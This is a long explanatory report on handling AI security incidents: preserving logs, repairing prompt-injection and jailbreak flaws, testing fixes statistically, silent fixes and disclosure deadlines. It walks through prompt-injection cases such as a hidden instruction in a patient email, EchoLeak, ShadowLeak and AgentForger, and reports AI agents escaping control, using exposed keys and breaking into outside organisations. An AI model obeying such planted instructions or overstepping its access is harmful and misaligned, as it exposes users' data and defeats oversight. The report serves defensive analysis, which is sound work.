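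The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI showed that a court can override a supplier's deletion policy. The newspaper wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and argued that users might delete the relevant conversations. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but now had to keep them for users of its free and paid consumer plans and for ordinary API customers, even though these people had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The order did not cover Enterprise customers, or API customers with zero data retention, whose prompts OpenAI did not store. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its privacy promises, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

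In October 2025 the court approved an agreement that released OpenAI from keeping new logs from 26 September onwards. The logs it had already saved stayed available to the publishers, and OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the publishers had identified. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

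For more than four months, customers could not fully rely on a supplier's promise to delete their data. A software company that used OpenAI's ordinary API that summer and had told a hospital that prompts were deleted after 30 days would have been wrong, through no fault of its own. The contract should therefore require a supplier to warn its customers, as far as the court allows, when it is ordered to keep their data.

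But zero data retention also removes the evidence needed to investigate when something goes wrong. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible in such cases, and suggest that strict conditions on which customers get it could at least reduce misuse. Those conditions would not help the hospital, whose problem is an outsider abusing a reputable customer.

Much of the loss is avoidable, because zero data retention at the laboratory doesn't stop the software company from keeping its own copy of every prompt it composes and every answer it receives. Under this arrangement the software company is the only party that can preserve them, and it should know this when it signs. It can't record any hidden reasoning, the filter's decisions or the version that really ran, because these stay inside the laboratory.

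A contract could close part of that gap by requiring the laboratory to store the time, the model version, the filter's decision and a hash of the text for each request, but not the text. The laboratory would add a random number to the text before hashing it, then send the number to the software company and delete its own copy, so that nobody could later test guesses against the hash. After an incident, the software company would produce the text and the number, and anyone could check them against the hash. This would confirm what the laboratory processed on Monday night without the laboratory having stored a patient's email.

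Privacy controls can slow an investigation even if the records exist. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's models made Claude's answers worse. At the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Anthropic explained that September that its internal rules limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not reported as feedback. The rules protected privacy but kept engineers from seeing the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. The investigation also took longer because the faults overlapped and showed up differently on different machines.

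Anthropic's rules seem right to me as a default, and they are better than letting every engineer browse.

Letting customers quickly give the supplier's engineers access to particular conversations would keep most of the protection. For example, the hospital could agree beforehand that two named engineers may read the requests from a stated two-minute window, and that the software company logs each time they do.

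### When the model has gone

Suppliers of hosted models retire old versions. If the supplier withdraws the version that was attacked, nobody outside the company can replay the attack, and a court or regulator that takes up the case later will have only transcripts to read.

Keeping a model's weights is not enough to reproduce a past request. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, which is more than customers can generally count on. But its faults that summer arose in the systems around the models. One came from a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip, so identical weights gave different answers on different machines. The laboratory would also need the serving software, the filter, the settings and a machine of the same kind to rerun Monday night's request.

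*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* proposes *model version attestation*, a time-stamped proof that others can check and that ties an observed behaviour to the exact model version, configuration, retrieved material and serving conditions behind it. In its example, a regulator has saved transcripts and the version name the provider reported, then learns that the provider has updated the model. No such proof is in general use yet, so the software company should run its 149 or more replays in the first week, while the version is still available, and save every result. The contract can also require the laboratory to keep an affected version working for investigators, perhaps for a year after an incident, even if it no longer sells access to that version.

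### OpenAI's search through 50 petabytes

OpenAI found the Services Australia break-in while searching its old training and evaluation logs for cases in which its agents had overstepped. According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, the company is going back month by month through about 50 petabytes of records. It starts with a broad search, AI models then review the results in three rounds, and people examine the cases that remain. The work uses about 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than half a million dollars a day.

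OpenAI notifies an organisation when a model bypassed the organisation's security controls without authorisation or made its service less available, and it leans towards notifying in doubtful cases. The more than 100 notices include cases where agents used exposed passwords or keys, injected commands, or posted on other people's websites, so a notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent obtained private data. One month into the search, OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face incident, but it expected more cases.

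Accounts from outside the company suggest that the picture is incomplete. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports that the company would not say when the agents had posted the images or whether they showed real people. California sued OpenAI in November. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", a higher number than the company had made public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed attacks. The state's figure and the public one also count different things, since one loss of control can affect many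 organisations or none. No court has ruled on the claims.

OpenAI needed the logs to warn those organisations, and it also used them to test its new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the July activity through the new system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after the incident, so the system should catch it.

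The search was expensive because OpenAI didn't know what it was looking for. The software company found the hospital group's leak in 75 minutes because it had an address to search for. A small supplier can't spend $15 million a month on an open-ended search, but it can store its logs so that a search for an address, a customer or a model version takes minutes.

### How long to keep it

The rules on retention cover different materials and start at different moments. The table gives the position in December 2026.

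| Source | What to keep | How long | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs of a high-risk system, as far as the provider or deployer controls them | At least six months | Starts with the other high-risk rules, from December 2027 |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Records of a serious incident and the response to it | At least five years | Voluntary, for companies that signed |
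| US defence contracts, clause 252.204-7012 | Images (complete copies) of affected systems, and captured network traffic | At least 90 days from the incident report | In force for contractors whose contracts include it |
| GDPR, Article 33(5) | The controller's own account of every personal data breach, its effects and the remedy | No period stated | In force |
| Anthropic's default in 2025, as Ezell and colleagues describe it | Prompts and outputs | 30 days; up to two years for detected breaches of its usage policy | Company policy |

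The American clause has the most practical design. Its 90-day period gives the Defense Department time to request the copies or decline them, so contractors need not store them indefinitely. The clause is also the only rule in the table that requires a copy of the whole system, but an image of the hospital's computers would not include any part of a model that runs at the laboratory.

The Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), it doesn't specify log fields for tool calls, for what an agent writes to its memory, or for tasks it hands to other agents. The six months can also run out before anyone recognises an attack that builds up slowly. Salesloft took about five months to detect the Drift attackers, close to the six-month minimum. OpenAI recorded the Services Australia break-in 54 days after it happened,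 by which time a log kept for only 30 days would have been gone.

Keeping a full record of every reply would create a security risk for a customer the size of the hospital. A year's records would cover some 110,000 exchanges, many with medical details, and would be a better target for attackers than the mailbox. The GDPR also forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. Storing the records would be easy. If each takes 100 kilobytes, 300 replies a day come to about 11 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

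The hospital and the software company could keep the full text of each exchange for 90 days, and for two years keep an outline with only the times, versions, tool names, recipients' domains and filter results. A year later, they could still have used the outline to find a message sent to an unfamiliar domain. When anyone suspects an incident, both parties stop deleting the relevant material until they and any authority involved have finished with it. Ezell and colleagues similarly propose a default period that companies extend when necessary for an investigation, and longer storage from the start where agents handle money or sensitive accounts.

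### Who may see it

Suppliers have good reasons to withhold some of this material. An attacker who learns a filter's exact scores can adjust a hostile email until it passes. A system prompt may contain much of what distinguishes a product from its competitors. The software company's logs for Monday night contain other hospitals' mail, which it has no right to show anyone.

None of these reasons applies to the customer's own exchanges. The hospital should be able to ask for all the assistant's inputs and outputs on its account, including tool calls, because it has to explain the leak to its patients and to the data-protection authority. The GDPR supports this request, since it obliges a processor to give the controller the information needed to show that it has met its duties, and to allow audits. The hospital may also fairly ask which model version ran, when the software company last changed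 its prompt or code, and whether a filter let the email through, though it doesn't need the filter's rules for that. It can also ask how many other customers the same attack reached, without their names.

The system prompt is the hardest item. The software company can call it a trade secret, but the hospital wants to know whether the company told the model to treat mail as information. If the company sent only a summary, it would be judging its own conduct. One option is to let an independent expert read the prompt under a duty of confidentiality and report on that question. Another is to show the relevant passage, black out the rest, and keep a hash of the full text on file in case of a later dispute.

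Ezell and colleagues split the material similarly, with redacted logs in the incident report and complete ones for investigators who ask. They note that developers have little incentive to share some of what they find. It is harder for affected third parties to get evidence than for customers. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had to ask OpenAI publicly to release the details of the attack for others in the industry to study. Even a state can struggle to get evidence. California served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and accuses it of stonewalling the investigation, while the company maintains that it has engaged constructively.

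The software company may also ask the hospital for the 43 records so that it can rebuild the exact prompt, and the laboratory may ask the software company for them. Both can start with invented records of the same length and layout, which will usually be enough. If the attack works only with the real records, the engineers can test it at the hospital so that no further copy leaves the building.

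## How flaws in AI systems are fixed and how a fix is checked

Once the engineers can replay Monday's email on a copy of the system, they can test which repairs work. Whether a repair counts as a fix or only a mitigation depends on how they describe the flaw. If the flaw is that the assistant can send one patient's records to somebody else, a few lines of code can remove it. If the flaw is that the model follows instructions in the emails it reads, the software company can't remove it, and the laboratory can probably only make it happen less often. A supplier that announces a fix should therefore say which flaw it fixed.

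### Six places to make a repair

The table runs roughly from the fastest repair to the slowest. The times are estimates for a hosted product whose supplier has engineers available.

| Place | Who has to act | Typical time | What it may break | Effect on the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions and connectors | Customer or software company | Minutes to hours | Every task that needed the access | Removes any harm that needed the access; the model still obeys hidden orders |
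| Application code | Software company | Days to weeks | Unusual but legitimate uses | Can remove a flaw in the application |
| System prompt | Software company | Hours to write, days to test | The behaviour of every answer | Makes it rarer |
| Input and output filters | Whoever runs the filter | Days to weeks | Harmless requests that resemble attacks | Makes it rarer |
| Further training | Laboratory | Weeks to months | Answers that customers have tested and rely on | Makes it rarer |
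| New model | Laboratory builds it; customers test it and switch | Months | Anything built around the old model's habits | Often rarer, sometimes with new flaws |

Reducing a model's permissions limits the damage any hostile email can do, however cleverly written, because the model can't use access it doesn't have. For example, Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's browser Atlas, whose agent clicks and types for the user, has a "logged out mode" in which the agent works without the user's accounts. This doesn't make the model any harder to fool.

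On Friday the software company changes its code so that the assistant replies only to patients' own addresses. A patient who hides instructions in his email could still get someone else's records, because the assistant is allowed to reply to him. A stronger fix is for the program to look up the sender before the model reads anything, fetch only that patient's file and reply only to the address in it. Then, even if the model follows the hidden instructions, it has no other patient's records to send. With this fix, the assistant can't reply to a daughter who writes for her father from her own address, so a clerk will have to answer her.

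The system prompt is quicker to edit than the code, so a company may change it first in an emergency, as OpenAI did when it was trying to make ChatGPT less flattering. But the prompt is hard to word well. Telling the model to treat emails as information and never as orders would also rule out a patient's emailed request to move an appointment, which the assistant is meant to carry out. The model has to distinguish the orders it should follow from those it shouldn't, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

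Similarly, a stricter filter catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary mail. If it wrongly blocks 1% of the hospital's 300 daily emails, three patients a day get no answer unless a clerk checks the blocked messages.

Further training changes the model's weights, so only the laboratory can do it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trains new versions of its browser agent on the attacks that currently succeed. By 22 December, OpenAI had released one such version to all Atlas users. The attacks also exposed weaknesses in the model's monitoring and in the safety instructions it receives. OpenAI could fix these without training.

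### Why prompt injection and jailbreaks mostly get mitigations

Database programmers solved a similar, older problem by sending commands and data separately, so that a database never runs a customer's name as a command. A language model instead receives the system prompt, the patient's request and the white text as one sequence. Markers can show where the email begins, and training can teach the model to give less weight to what comes after them, but the model does not do this every time.

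Adir Gruss of Aim Security, the company that found EchoLeak, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that the basic design flaw of agents is that they handle trusted and untrusted data "in the same 'thought process'". He expects a lasting remedy to come either from models that distinguish instructions from data more reliably or from mandatory controls in the applications around them. Work on such controls can start now, and the hospital's code repair is an example of one.

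OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its December post, where it compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Aim Security sells protection for AI agents and OpenAI sells the agents, so each has a commercial reason to describe the problem as lasting. Their agreement is still some evidence that it is, because the technical explanation does not depend on who gives it.

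Jailbreaks are hard to remove because a permitted request and a forbidden one can have the same words and differ only in purpose, as when a pharmacist and a poisoner both ask about a lethal dose. A model that refused every wording a poisoner might use would also refuse the pharmacist. Anthropic accepted this kind of trade-off with its new classifier for Claude Fable 5, which blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Piao and colleagues list it as an open question whether anyone can "patch" a model at all.

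Disclosure policies allow a flaw to be published before it is completely removed. OpenAI, for example, is willing to agree on a publication date with the finder once there is a solution "or sufficient mitigation". If publication had to wait for complete removal, most reports of prompt injection would stay secret permanently.

### How long real repairs took

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the shortest time to a fix. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take over that computer for the session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

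In 2026 the security firm Zenity reported AgentForger, a flaw in the ChatGPT tool that companies use to build their own agents. One click on a hostile link could create an agent that had an employee's access and followed the attacker's instructions. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) gives the dates. ShadowLeak, a flaw found by the security firm Radware, resembles the hospital's case because a hostile email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out personal data from the user's mailbox. Security Affairs' *ShadowLeak* reproduces Radware's timeline.

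| Flaw | Reported | Repaired | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Agent, two vulnerabilities | July 2025 | The same month | Within one business day |
| AgentForger | 4 June 2026 | By 8 June | Within four days |
| Another flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode | 4 August 2025 | By 18 August | Within two weeks |
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August; marked as resolved on 3 September | About six weeks |
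| EchoLeak | January 2025 | First attempt in April, complete by 11 June | About five months |

The third row comes from a press release by Aurascape (2025), which found the flaw. The suppliers made all five repairs on their own servers, so hosting alone doesn't explain why some were quick. The reporting channel doesn't explain it either, because reports of both AgentForger and ShadowLeak reached OpenAI through Bugcrowd, which passed on the ShadowLeak report within a day.

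The cause of the flaw explains more. AgentForger depended on a single link parameter that accepted too much, and OpenAI removed the parameter. CAISI's attack combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with a prompt injection. OpenAI hasn't published which part it repaired, but fixing the software vulnerabilities would stop the attack without changing the model. ShadowLeak abused Deep Research's ability to read mail and open web addresses. The agent needs both to work, so removing either would have removed much of what the product does.

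The time a fix took also depended on the people involved. CAISI's team had early access to ChatGPT Agent and already worked with OpenAI, so its report probably needed little explaining. Gruss told Goldman that five months was on the "(very) high side", partly because Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and teach them about a new kind of vulnerability. Microsoft then tried a repair in April and found further problems in May. A company that has kept the people and notes from one report should handle later reports of the same kind faster.

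Five cases can't show what is typical, especially since finders and suppliers both publicise repairs that went well and seldom announce flaws that are still open.

### How many clean attempts show that a repair works

Suppose the hidden text worked in 4 of 200 replays before the repair. The engineers now replay it *n* times and it never works. The formula for failed replays, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, then gives the highest success rate *p* that is still plausible at the 95% level. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln 0.05 is −2.996, the upper bound is

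p ≈ 3/n.

If a flaw does not recur in n attempts to reproduce it, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred attempts without a recurrence put the bound near 3%, and 300 put it near 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes at least 299 attempts, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is 0.0495 and 0.99²⁹⁸ is just above 0.05.

Proving a repair takes more attempts than reproducing the flaw. For an attack with a 2% success rate, 149 attempts are enough to reproduce it. If the attack fails in all 149 attempts after the repair, the engineer has shown only that the rate is now below the original 2%. Showing that the rate has fallen to a tenth of that takes 1,497 attempts without a success.

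The team should set the number of attempts before it starts. If one of the 299 attempts succeeds, the team should not run another hundred and call the result good. A plan that allows one success needs 473 attempts to support the same claim of "below 1%", and the team has to choose that plan in advance. Otherwise it could keep adding attempts until it passes by chance.

Even an attack success rate below 1% may be too high. If the true rate after the repair is 0.5%, an attacker who sends 300 emails has a 78% chance that at least one works. For an attack that costs nothing to repeat, the test is mainly useful for catching repairs that failed.

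The same formula can estimate how often the new filter blocks legitimate emails. If the engineers run 299 ordinary patient emails through it and it blocks none, it probably blocks fewer than 1% of them, or fewer than three a day at the hospital. Many teams will find this estimate more important than the one for attacks, because patients write far more often than attackers.

Both results apply only to the version that the engineers tested. The company should keep Monday's email and the ordinary emails as a test set and rerun it after every change to the prompt, the code or the model. It should also send the repaired version to the finder, who knows the attack best. Radware, which found ShadowLeak, wrote "No communication to us" beside the early August repair in its timeline, so it had no invitation to test the fix.

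### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three assumes that the next attempt resembles the earlier ones. An attacker whose email stops working writes a different one, and 299 replays in which the old email failed don't show whether the new one will fail too.

Varying the tests helps less than it seems to. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to reword the email and 50 of them get past the repair. If the engineers try 299 at random, there is about a 22% chance that none will get through and the repair will look good. The attacker starts from whatever nearly worked and improves it, instead of choosing at random.

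Researchers can improve an attack quickly. Radware sent OpenAI a more reliable version of ShadowLeak one day after its first report. CAISI at first thought the two vulnerabilities it had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It then found a way to combine them with a prompt injection, and the full attack worked about half the time, though a test of the vulnerabilities alone would have shown a success rate of zero.

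Attackers adapt, so a supplier needs testers who do too. OpenAI has trained a language model to attack the browser agent in Atlas. The attacking model proposes a hostile text, and a simulator runs the agent on it. The attacking model then receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the text and tries again, several times. In one demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. The attacking model has an advantage over outside attackers, who don't see the agent's reasoning, but it can still miss attacks. OpenAI's post gives no success rates from before and after the Atlas update.

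The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, both by hand and with automated attacks. From May to August 2025, its testers attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again, with meetings about once a week. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to some by changing how it enforced its policies, and to some by training its classifiers further.

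Their progress is best described in terms of effort. By the end, the testers could still find jailbreaks that got past the whole system, but these took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms along the way. The testers could continue because OpenAI had switched off account bans for them. A real attacker would probably have lost the account first. (OpenAI published this account, though it attributes the judgement that the safeguards had become substantially stronger to the institute.)

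Customers should also ask how much effort went into trying to get around a fix. A supplier might report that it replayed the reported email 1,500 times without success. It would be more useful to report that two people who knew how the fix works spent a week trying to get around it, and how far they got. A fix that stops the reported attack may leave room for others. Radware confirmed that its ShadowLeak attack no longer works, but told SecurityWeek that it still saw a fairly large threat surface.

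### Silent fixes

A *silent fix* is a repair that the supplier makes without telling customers that the flaw existed. This is easy with hosted systems, since customers have nothing to install. For years the CVE Program's rules supported the practice. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud-Service Security Update* (2022) quotes a 2019 rule that allowed a CVE identifier for a cloud vulnerability that "requires customer or peer action to resolve".

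Microsoft changed its practice in 2024, when its *Toward greater transparency* promised identifiers for critical cloud vulnerabilities whether or not customers had to do anything. It cited new CVE rules, which recommend publication if a vulnerability could cause significant harm or if others need to act or assess their risk. Google Cloud made the same decision that year, according to SecurityWeek. One result is the identifier for EchoLeak, which Microsoft published purely for transparency, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*.

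Microsoft publishes advisories that require no customer action, but tags them so that customers can filter them out. This seems better than staying quiet, because "no action required" usually means only that there is nothing to install. The customer may still have to search its logs, replace passwords or, in healthcare, tell its patients. Tagging also addresses suppliers' argument for staying quiet, which is that security teams already receive more advisories than they can read and those requiring no action waste their time. According to Security Point Break (2026), customers can audit logs, review their settings and trust the supplier after a cloud repair.

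Sometimes customers can't even audit. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* cites a report by Radware's researchers, who wrote that the theft would leave no network-level evidence, so a business using ChatGPT could hardly detect it. The data left from OpenAI's servers. Radware had seen no sign of exploitation, but only OpenAI was in a position to check.

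Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and the public heard about it on 11 June. Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers. By the time of disclosure, a customer that deletes its logs after 90 days could look back only to 13 March, so it had no logs with which to check Microsoft's statement for January and February.

One dispute concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which runs on the customer's own machine. Its *sandbox* is a barrier that limits which internet addresses the assistant can reach. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* covers two flaws in the sandbox, both present since its general release on 20 October 2025.

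- Anthropic repaired one on 26 November. Its CVE identifier names a software library inside Claude Code, which many users have never heard of.
- Anthropic repaired the other in a release of 31 March 2026, 162 days after the sandbox came out. The flaw got no identifier, and the release notes did not mention it.

The researcher Aonan Guan, who reported the second flaw on 3 April, objected that teams whose sandbox had effectively been off were never told. Anthropic replied that its own staff had found and fixed the flaw before his report and that the change had been in a public code repository since 27 March. This settles who found the flaw first but doesn't answer the complaint about notice. People who study code for weaknesses, including attackers, can most easily read a change in a public repository. The national agency ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass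 Sandbox Restrictions* eventually advised users to update.

Anthropic has been able to issue CVE identifiers itself since 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026).

A workable rule is to publish an advisory whenever a flaw could have exposed a customer's data or let a stranger act in the customer's name. If a laboratory that adjusts its filters several times a week against new jailbreaks published an advisory for every change, it would overwhelm its customers and help attackers see which jailbreaks it had noticed. Each advisory should give the dates when the flaw opened and closed, the affected products and model versions, the data an attacker could have reached, and how far back the supplier searched its logs for signs of abuse.

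In the hospital's case, the laboratory restores its filter on Wednesday, which repairs it for every customer. But the filter was weak from Sunday to Wednesday, and any hospital that received a hostile email in that time needs to check what its assistant sent. If the laboratory restores the filter without telling its customers, only the hospitals that already know about the attack will check.

### Version pinning

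Many customers don't want a hosted model to change while they are using it. *Version pinning* means requesting a particular dated version of a model by name, so that the model stays the same until the customer chooses another version. The software company pins its version because it has tested its prompt and code against it, and a newer one might misread dates.

Pinning also delays fixes. Suppose the company pinned a version in March, and in September the laboratory released one that is much better at ignoring instructions hidden in emails. The laboratory's announcement of the fix is accurate, but the hospital's assistant still runs on the March version, and the hospital probably doesn't know this.

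Whether a fix reaches a customer who has pinned a model version depends on where the supplier made it. A new filter in front of the model can protect every version if the supplier applies it to the old ones too. Changes to permissions and application code don't depend on the version. Further training changes the weights, so a pinned customer gets that fix only by switching to a newer version.

Installed software has the same problem. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026), Claude Code users with automatic updates received the fix for a flaw published in February 2026, while those who update by hand had to install it themselves. An organisation that runs a downloaded model on its own machines has in effect pinned itself to that version permanently.

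If laboratories forced software companies to change versions by withdrawing flawed ones at once, the software company would have to put an untested model in front of patients. It would be better for the laboratory to publish an advisory that names the affected versions and states whether its filters cover them. The software company would then run its test set, including the hostile email and the ordinary ones, on the new version and move to it within a period set by the contract, perhaps two weeks for a flaw that exposes records. If it couldn't move in time, it would tell the hospital which version it was still using and which permissions to withdraw until it had moved.

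## How long a supplier should have to fix a flaw

Suppose that a month after the leak, a researcher finds a new way to make the hospital's assistant hand over records. She reports it to the software company and asks how long the repair will take. The answer depends on which step counts as the repair. The company can reply within an hour, stop the assistant from sending mail within a day and change its code within three weeks, but a model that is harder to fool won't arrive before the summer. The researcher also has a date in mind for publishing her finding.

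### Four clocks, and the customer's own

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to acknowledge | The report arrives | A person at the supplier answers it | Supplier |
| Time to mitigate | The report arrives | The flaw is harder to exploit or does less harm | Supplier, and often the customer |
| Time to fix | The report arrives | Tests no longer find the flaw | Whoever owns the faulty component |
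| Disclosure deadline | The finder sends the report | The finder publishes | Finder |
| Time to install | The supplier releases a fix | The customer is running it | Customer |

People often confuse the disclosure deadline with the time a supplier has to fix a flaw. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* covers two November 2026 announcements, one by Google's Project Zero team and one by Anthropic. Neither organization can order another company to patch anything. Each decides only when to publish what it has found, so a company that doesn't mind the publicity can take a year to fix the flaw.

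Customers can install a fix only after the supplier releases it, and some may not do so until after the finder has published the flaw. If a supplier releases a fix on day 28 and the finder publishes on day 30, a hospital that updates its software once a month may run the flawed version for another four weeks while anyone can read how to attack it. A hosted product needs no installation time, unless somebody has pinned an old version. Finders seldom know how long installation takes. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of the team's reports, has a column for the date when a fix first protected a user's device. The entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 flaws that suppliers had fixed by 3 November 2026.

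### How 90 days became the norm

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' software, had a 90-day disclosure deadline, which Google (2015) extended to the rest of the company. Google argued that attackers invest far more than defenders in finding vulnerabilities, so skilled attackers often already know about a flaw that Google has just found. It called the 90-day deadline "middle-of-the-road" but didn't derive the number from anything. ZDI, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers, allowed 120 days.

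Google Project Zero (2019) counted 1,927 issues since February 2015. Vendors had fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within the 90-day deadline and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. The team had published the remaining 60 without a patch.

The team then changed its policy more than once on flaws that vendors fix early. Willis (2020) announced "Full 90", under which Project Zero published on day 90 even if the vendor had fixed the flaw on day 20. Willis (2021) announced its replacement, "90+30", which gave users 30 days to install a patch before the details came out. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77. In 2025 the team also began publicly naming the vendor and product within about a week of each report, without technical details (Willis, 2025).

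### What changed in November 2026

On 13 November Project Zero went back to publishing flaws at a fixed deadline, and announced that the deadline would come sooner. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives the schedule of the new policy, called "Full X". Three days later Anthropic shortened its deadlines for vulnerabilities that its Claude models find in other people's software, and set out the new terms in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. OpenAI also looks for flaws in other companies' software, but its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) normally leaves publication to the vendor.

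| | Project Zero | Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | OpenAI, policy of 22 September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary deadline | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | None; it usually publishes only with the vendor's consent |
| Attackers already using the flaw | Follows a separate Google policy | 7 days, with 7 more on request | May publish or tell third parties without consent in certain circumstances |
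| Vendor needs longer | No grace period; rare exceptions for hardware | 14 more days if the vendor is making progress | No date to extend |
| Vendor fixes the flaw early | Publishes on the planned day anyway | Generally waits 30 days after the patch before giving full details | Still asks for consent |

Anthropic's rules are somewhat unclear about when it will publish details of a flaw. It aims to share details when the deadline passes or a patch appears, whichever comes first, but it generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing "full technical details". The security firm VulnCheck called the equivalent sentences in the previous version contradictory. The two rules are compatible if Anthropic means to publish a short description first and the full analysis later, but a vendor would have to guess what the short description would include.

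These policies bind the companies that receive reports from Project Zero and Anthropic, but they don't set how fast Google or Anthropic must act on reports from others. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* governs vulnerabilities in the company's own systems, so the 30 days don't apply when a researcher reports a flaw in Claude Code. Google's rule for incoming reports is the reverse of Full X. Google's *Expanding Transparency* commits the company to automatically publishing reports that it receives from December 2026 and rewards with at least $10,000, but no sooner than 30 days after it has fixed the flaw. An unfixed flaw therefore stays private under that rule unless the finder publishes it, which Google allows with reasonable notice.

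Project Zero holds Google's own product teams to the same deadlines as everyone else. On 3 November, six of Project Zero's 2026 reports had passed 90 days without a fix, and five of those concerned Android or Google's Pixel phones.

### The case for shorter deadlines

The argument against long deadlines is that secrecy protects users less than it used to, so the extra time adds little safety. This argument depends on several claims, some better supported than others.

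*Other people will find the same flaw soon.* Google receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. That is good evidence that people now find the same flaws more often, though part of the increase must come from more people sending more reports. The count also leaves out anyone who finds a flaw and doesn't report it. VulnCheck found that maintainers had already patched some of the flaws that Anthropic reported, including one in the encryption library OpenSSL that another firm had found first. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities* cites a paper in which publicly available models, under controlled conditions, found some of the vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Anthropic itself reports "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery", according to ITPro, but gives no figure.

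*A patch shows attackers where the flaw was.* They can compare the old program with the new one to find what changed. Language models make this so fast that Project Zero now assumes attackers need no time to turn a patch into a working attack, an assumption it calls "reasonable, though imperfect". On that assumption, withholding the details for a month after a patch mostly hides them from defenders. Anthropic evidently disagrees, since it still allows users 30 days to install a patch. But a patch reveals the flaw this way only in software that customers install. When a laboratory changes a filter on its own machines, attackers have no new version to compare with the old one.

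In May 2026, a contributor to an open-source security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) worried that maintainers now paste embargoed vulnerability reports into public AI services when they write fixes. If the operators train on those prompts, another user might later get the information out of the model, and the contributor asked whether shorter embargoes would help. The worry is plausible, but the message describes no case of this happening. A contract that forbids training on the prompts would address it more directly than a shorter embargo.

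The case for a shorter deadline also depends on the unstated premise that suppliers work faster when they have less time. If they don't, a shorter deadline only lets attackers read about more unfixed flaws.

### A simple model of rediscovery

Let λ be the daily rate at which other people find the flaw. If the rate is constant, the chance that at least one of them has found it by day T is

1 − e^(−λT).

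All three rates in the table are invented for illustration. At a rate of 1 in 300 a day, the chance of rediscovery is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%, in 90 days and 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%, in 30 days.

| Daily rate | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 3,000 | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 1 in 300 | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| 1 in 30 | 63% | 86% | 95% |

The length of the deadline hardly matters at the lowest rate, but at the highest even 30 days is uncomfortably long. These figures also count people who rediscover the flaw but would not misuse it. If only one in five rediscoverers would misuse it, the figures in the middle row fall to about 2% in 30 days and 6% in 90.

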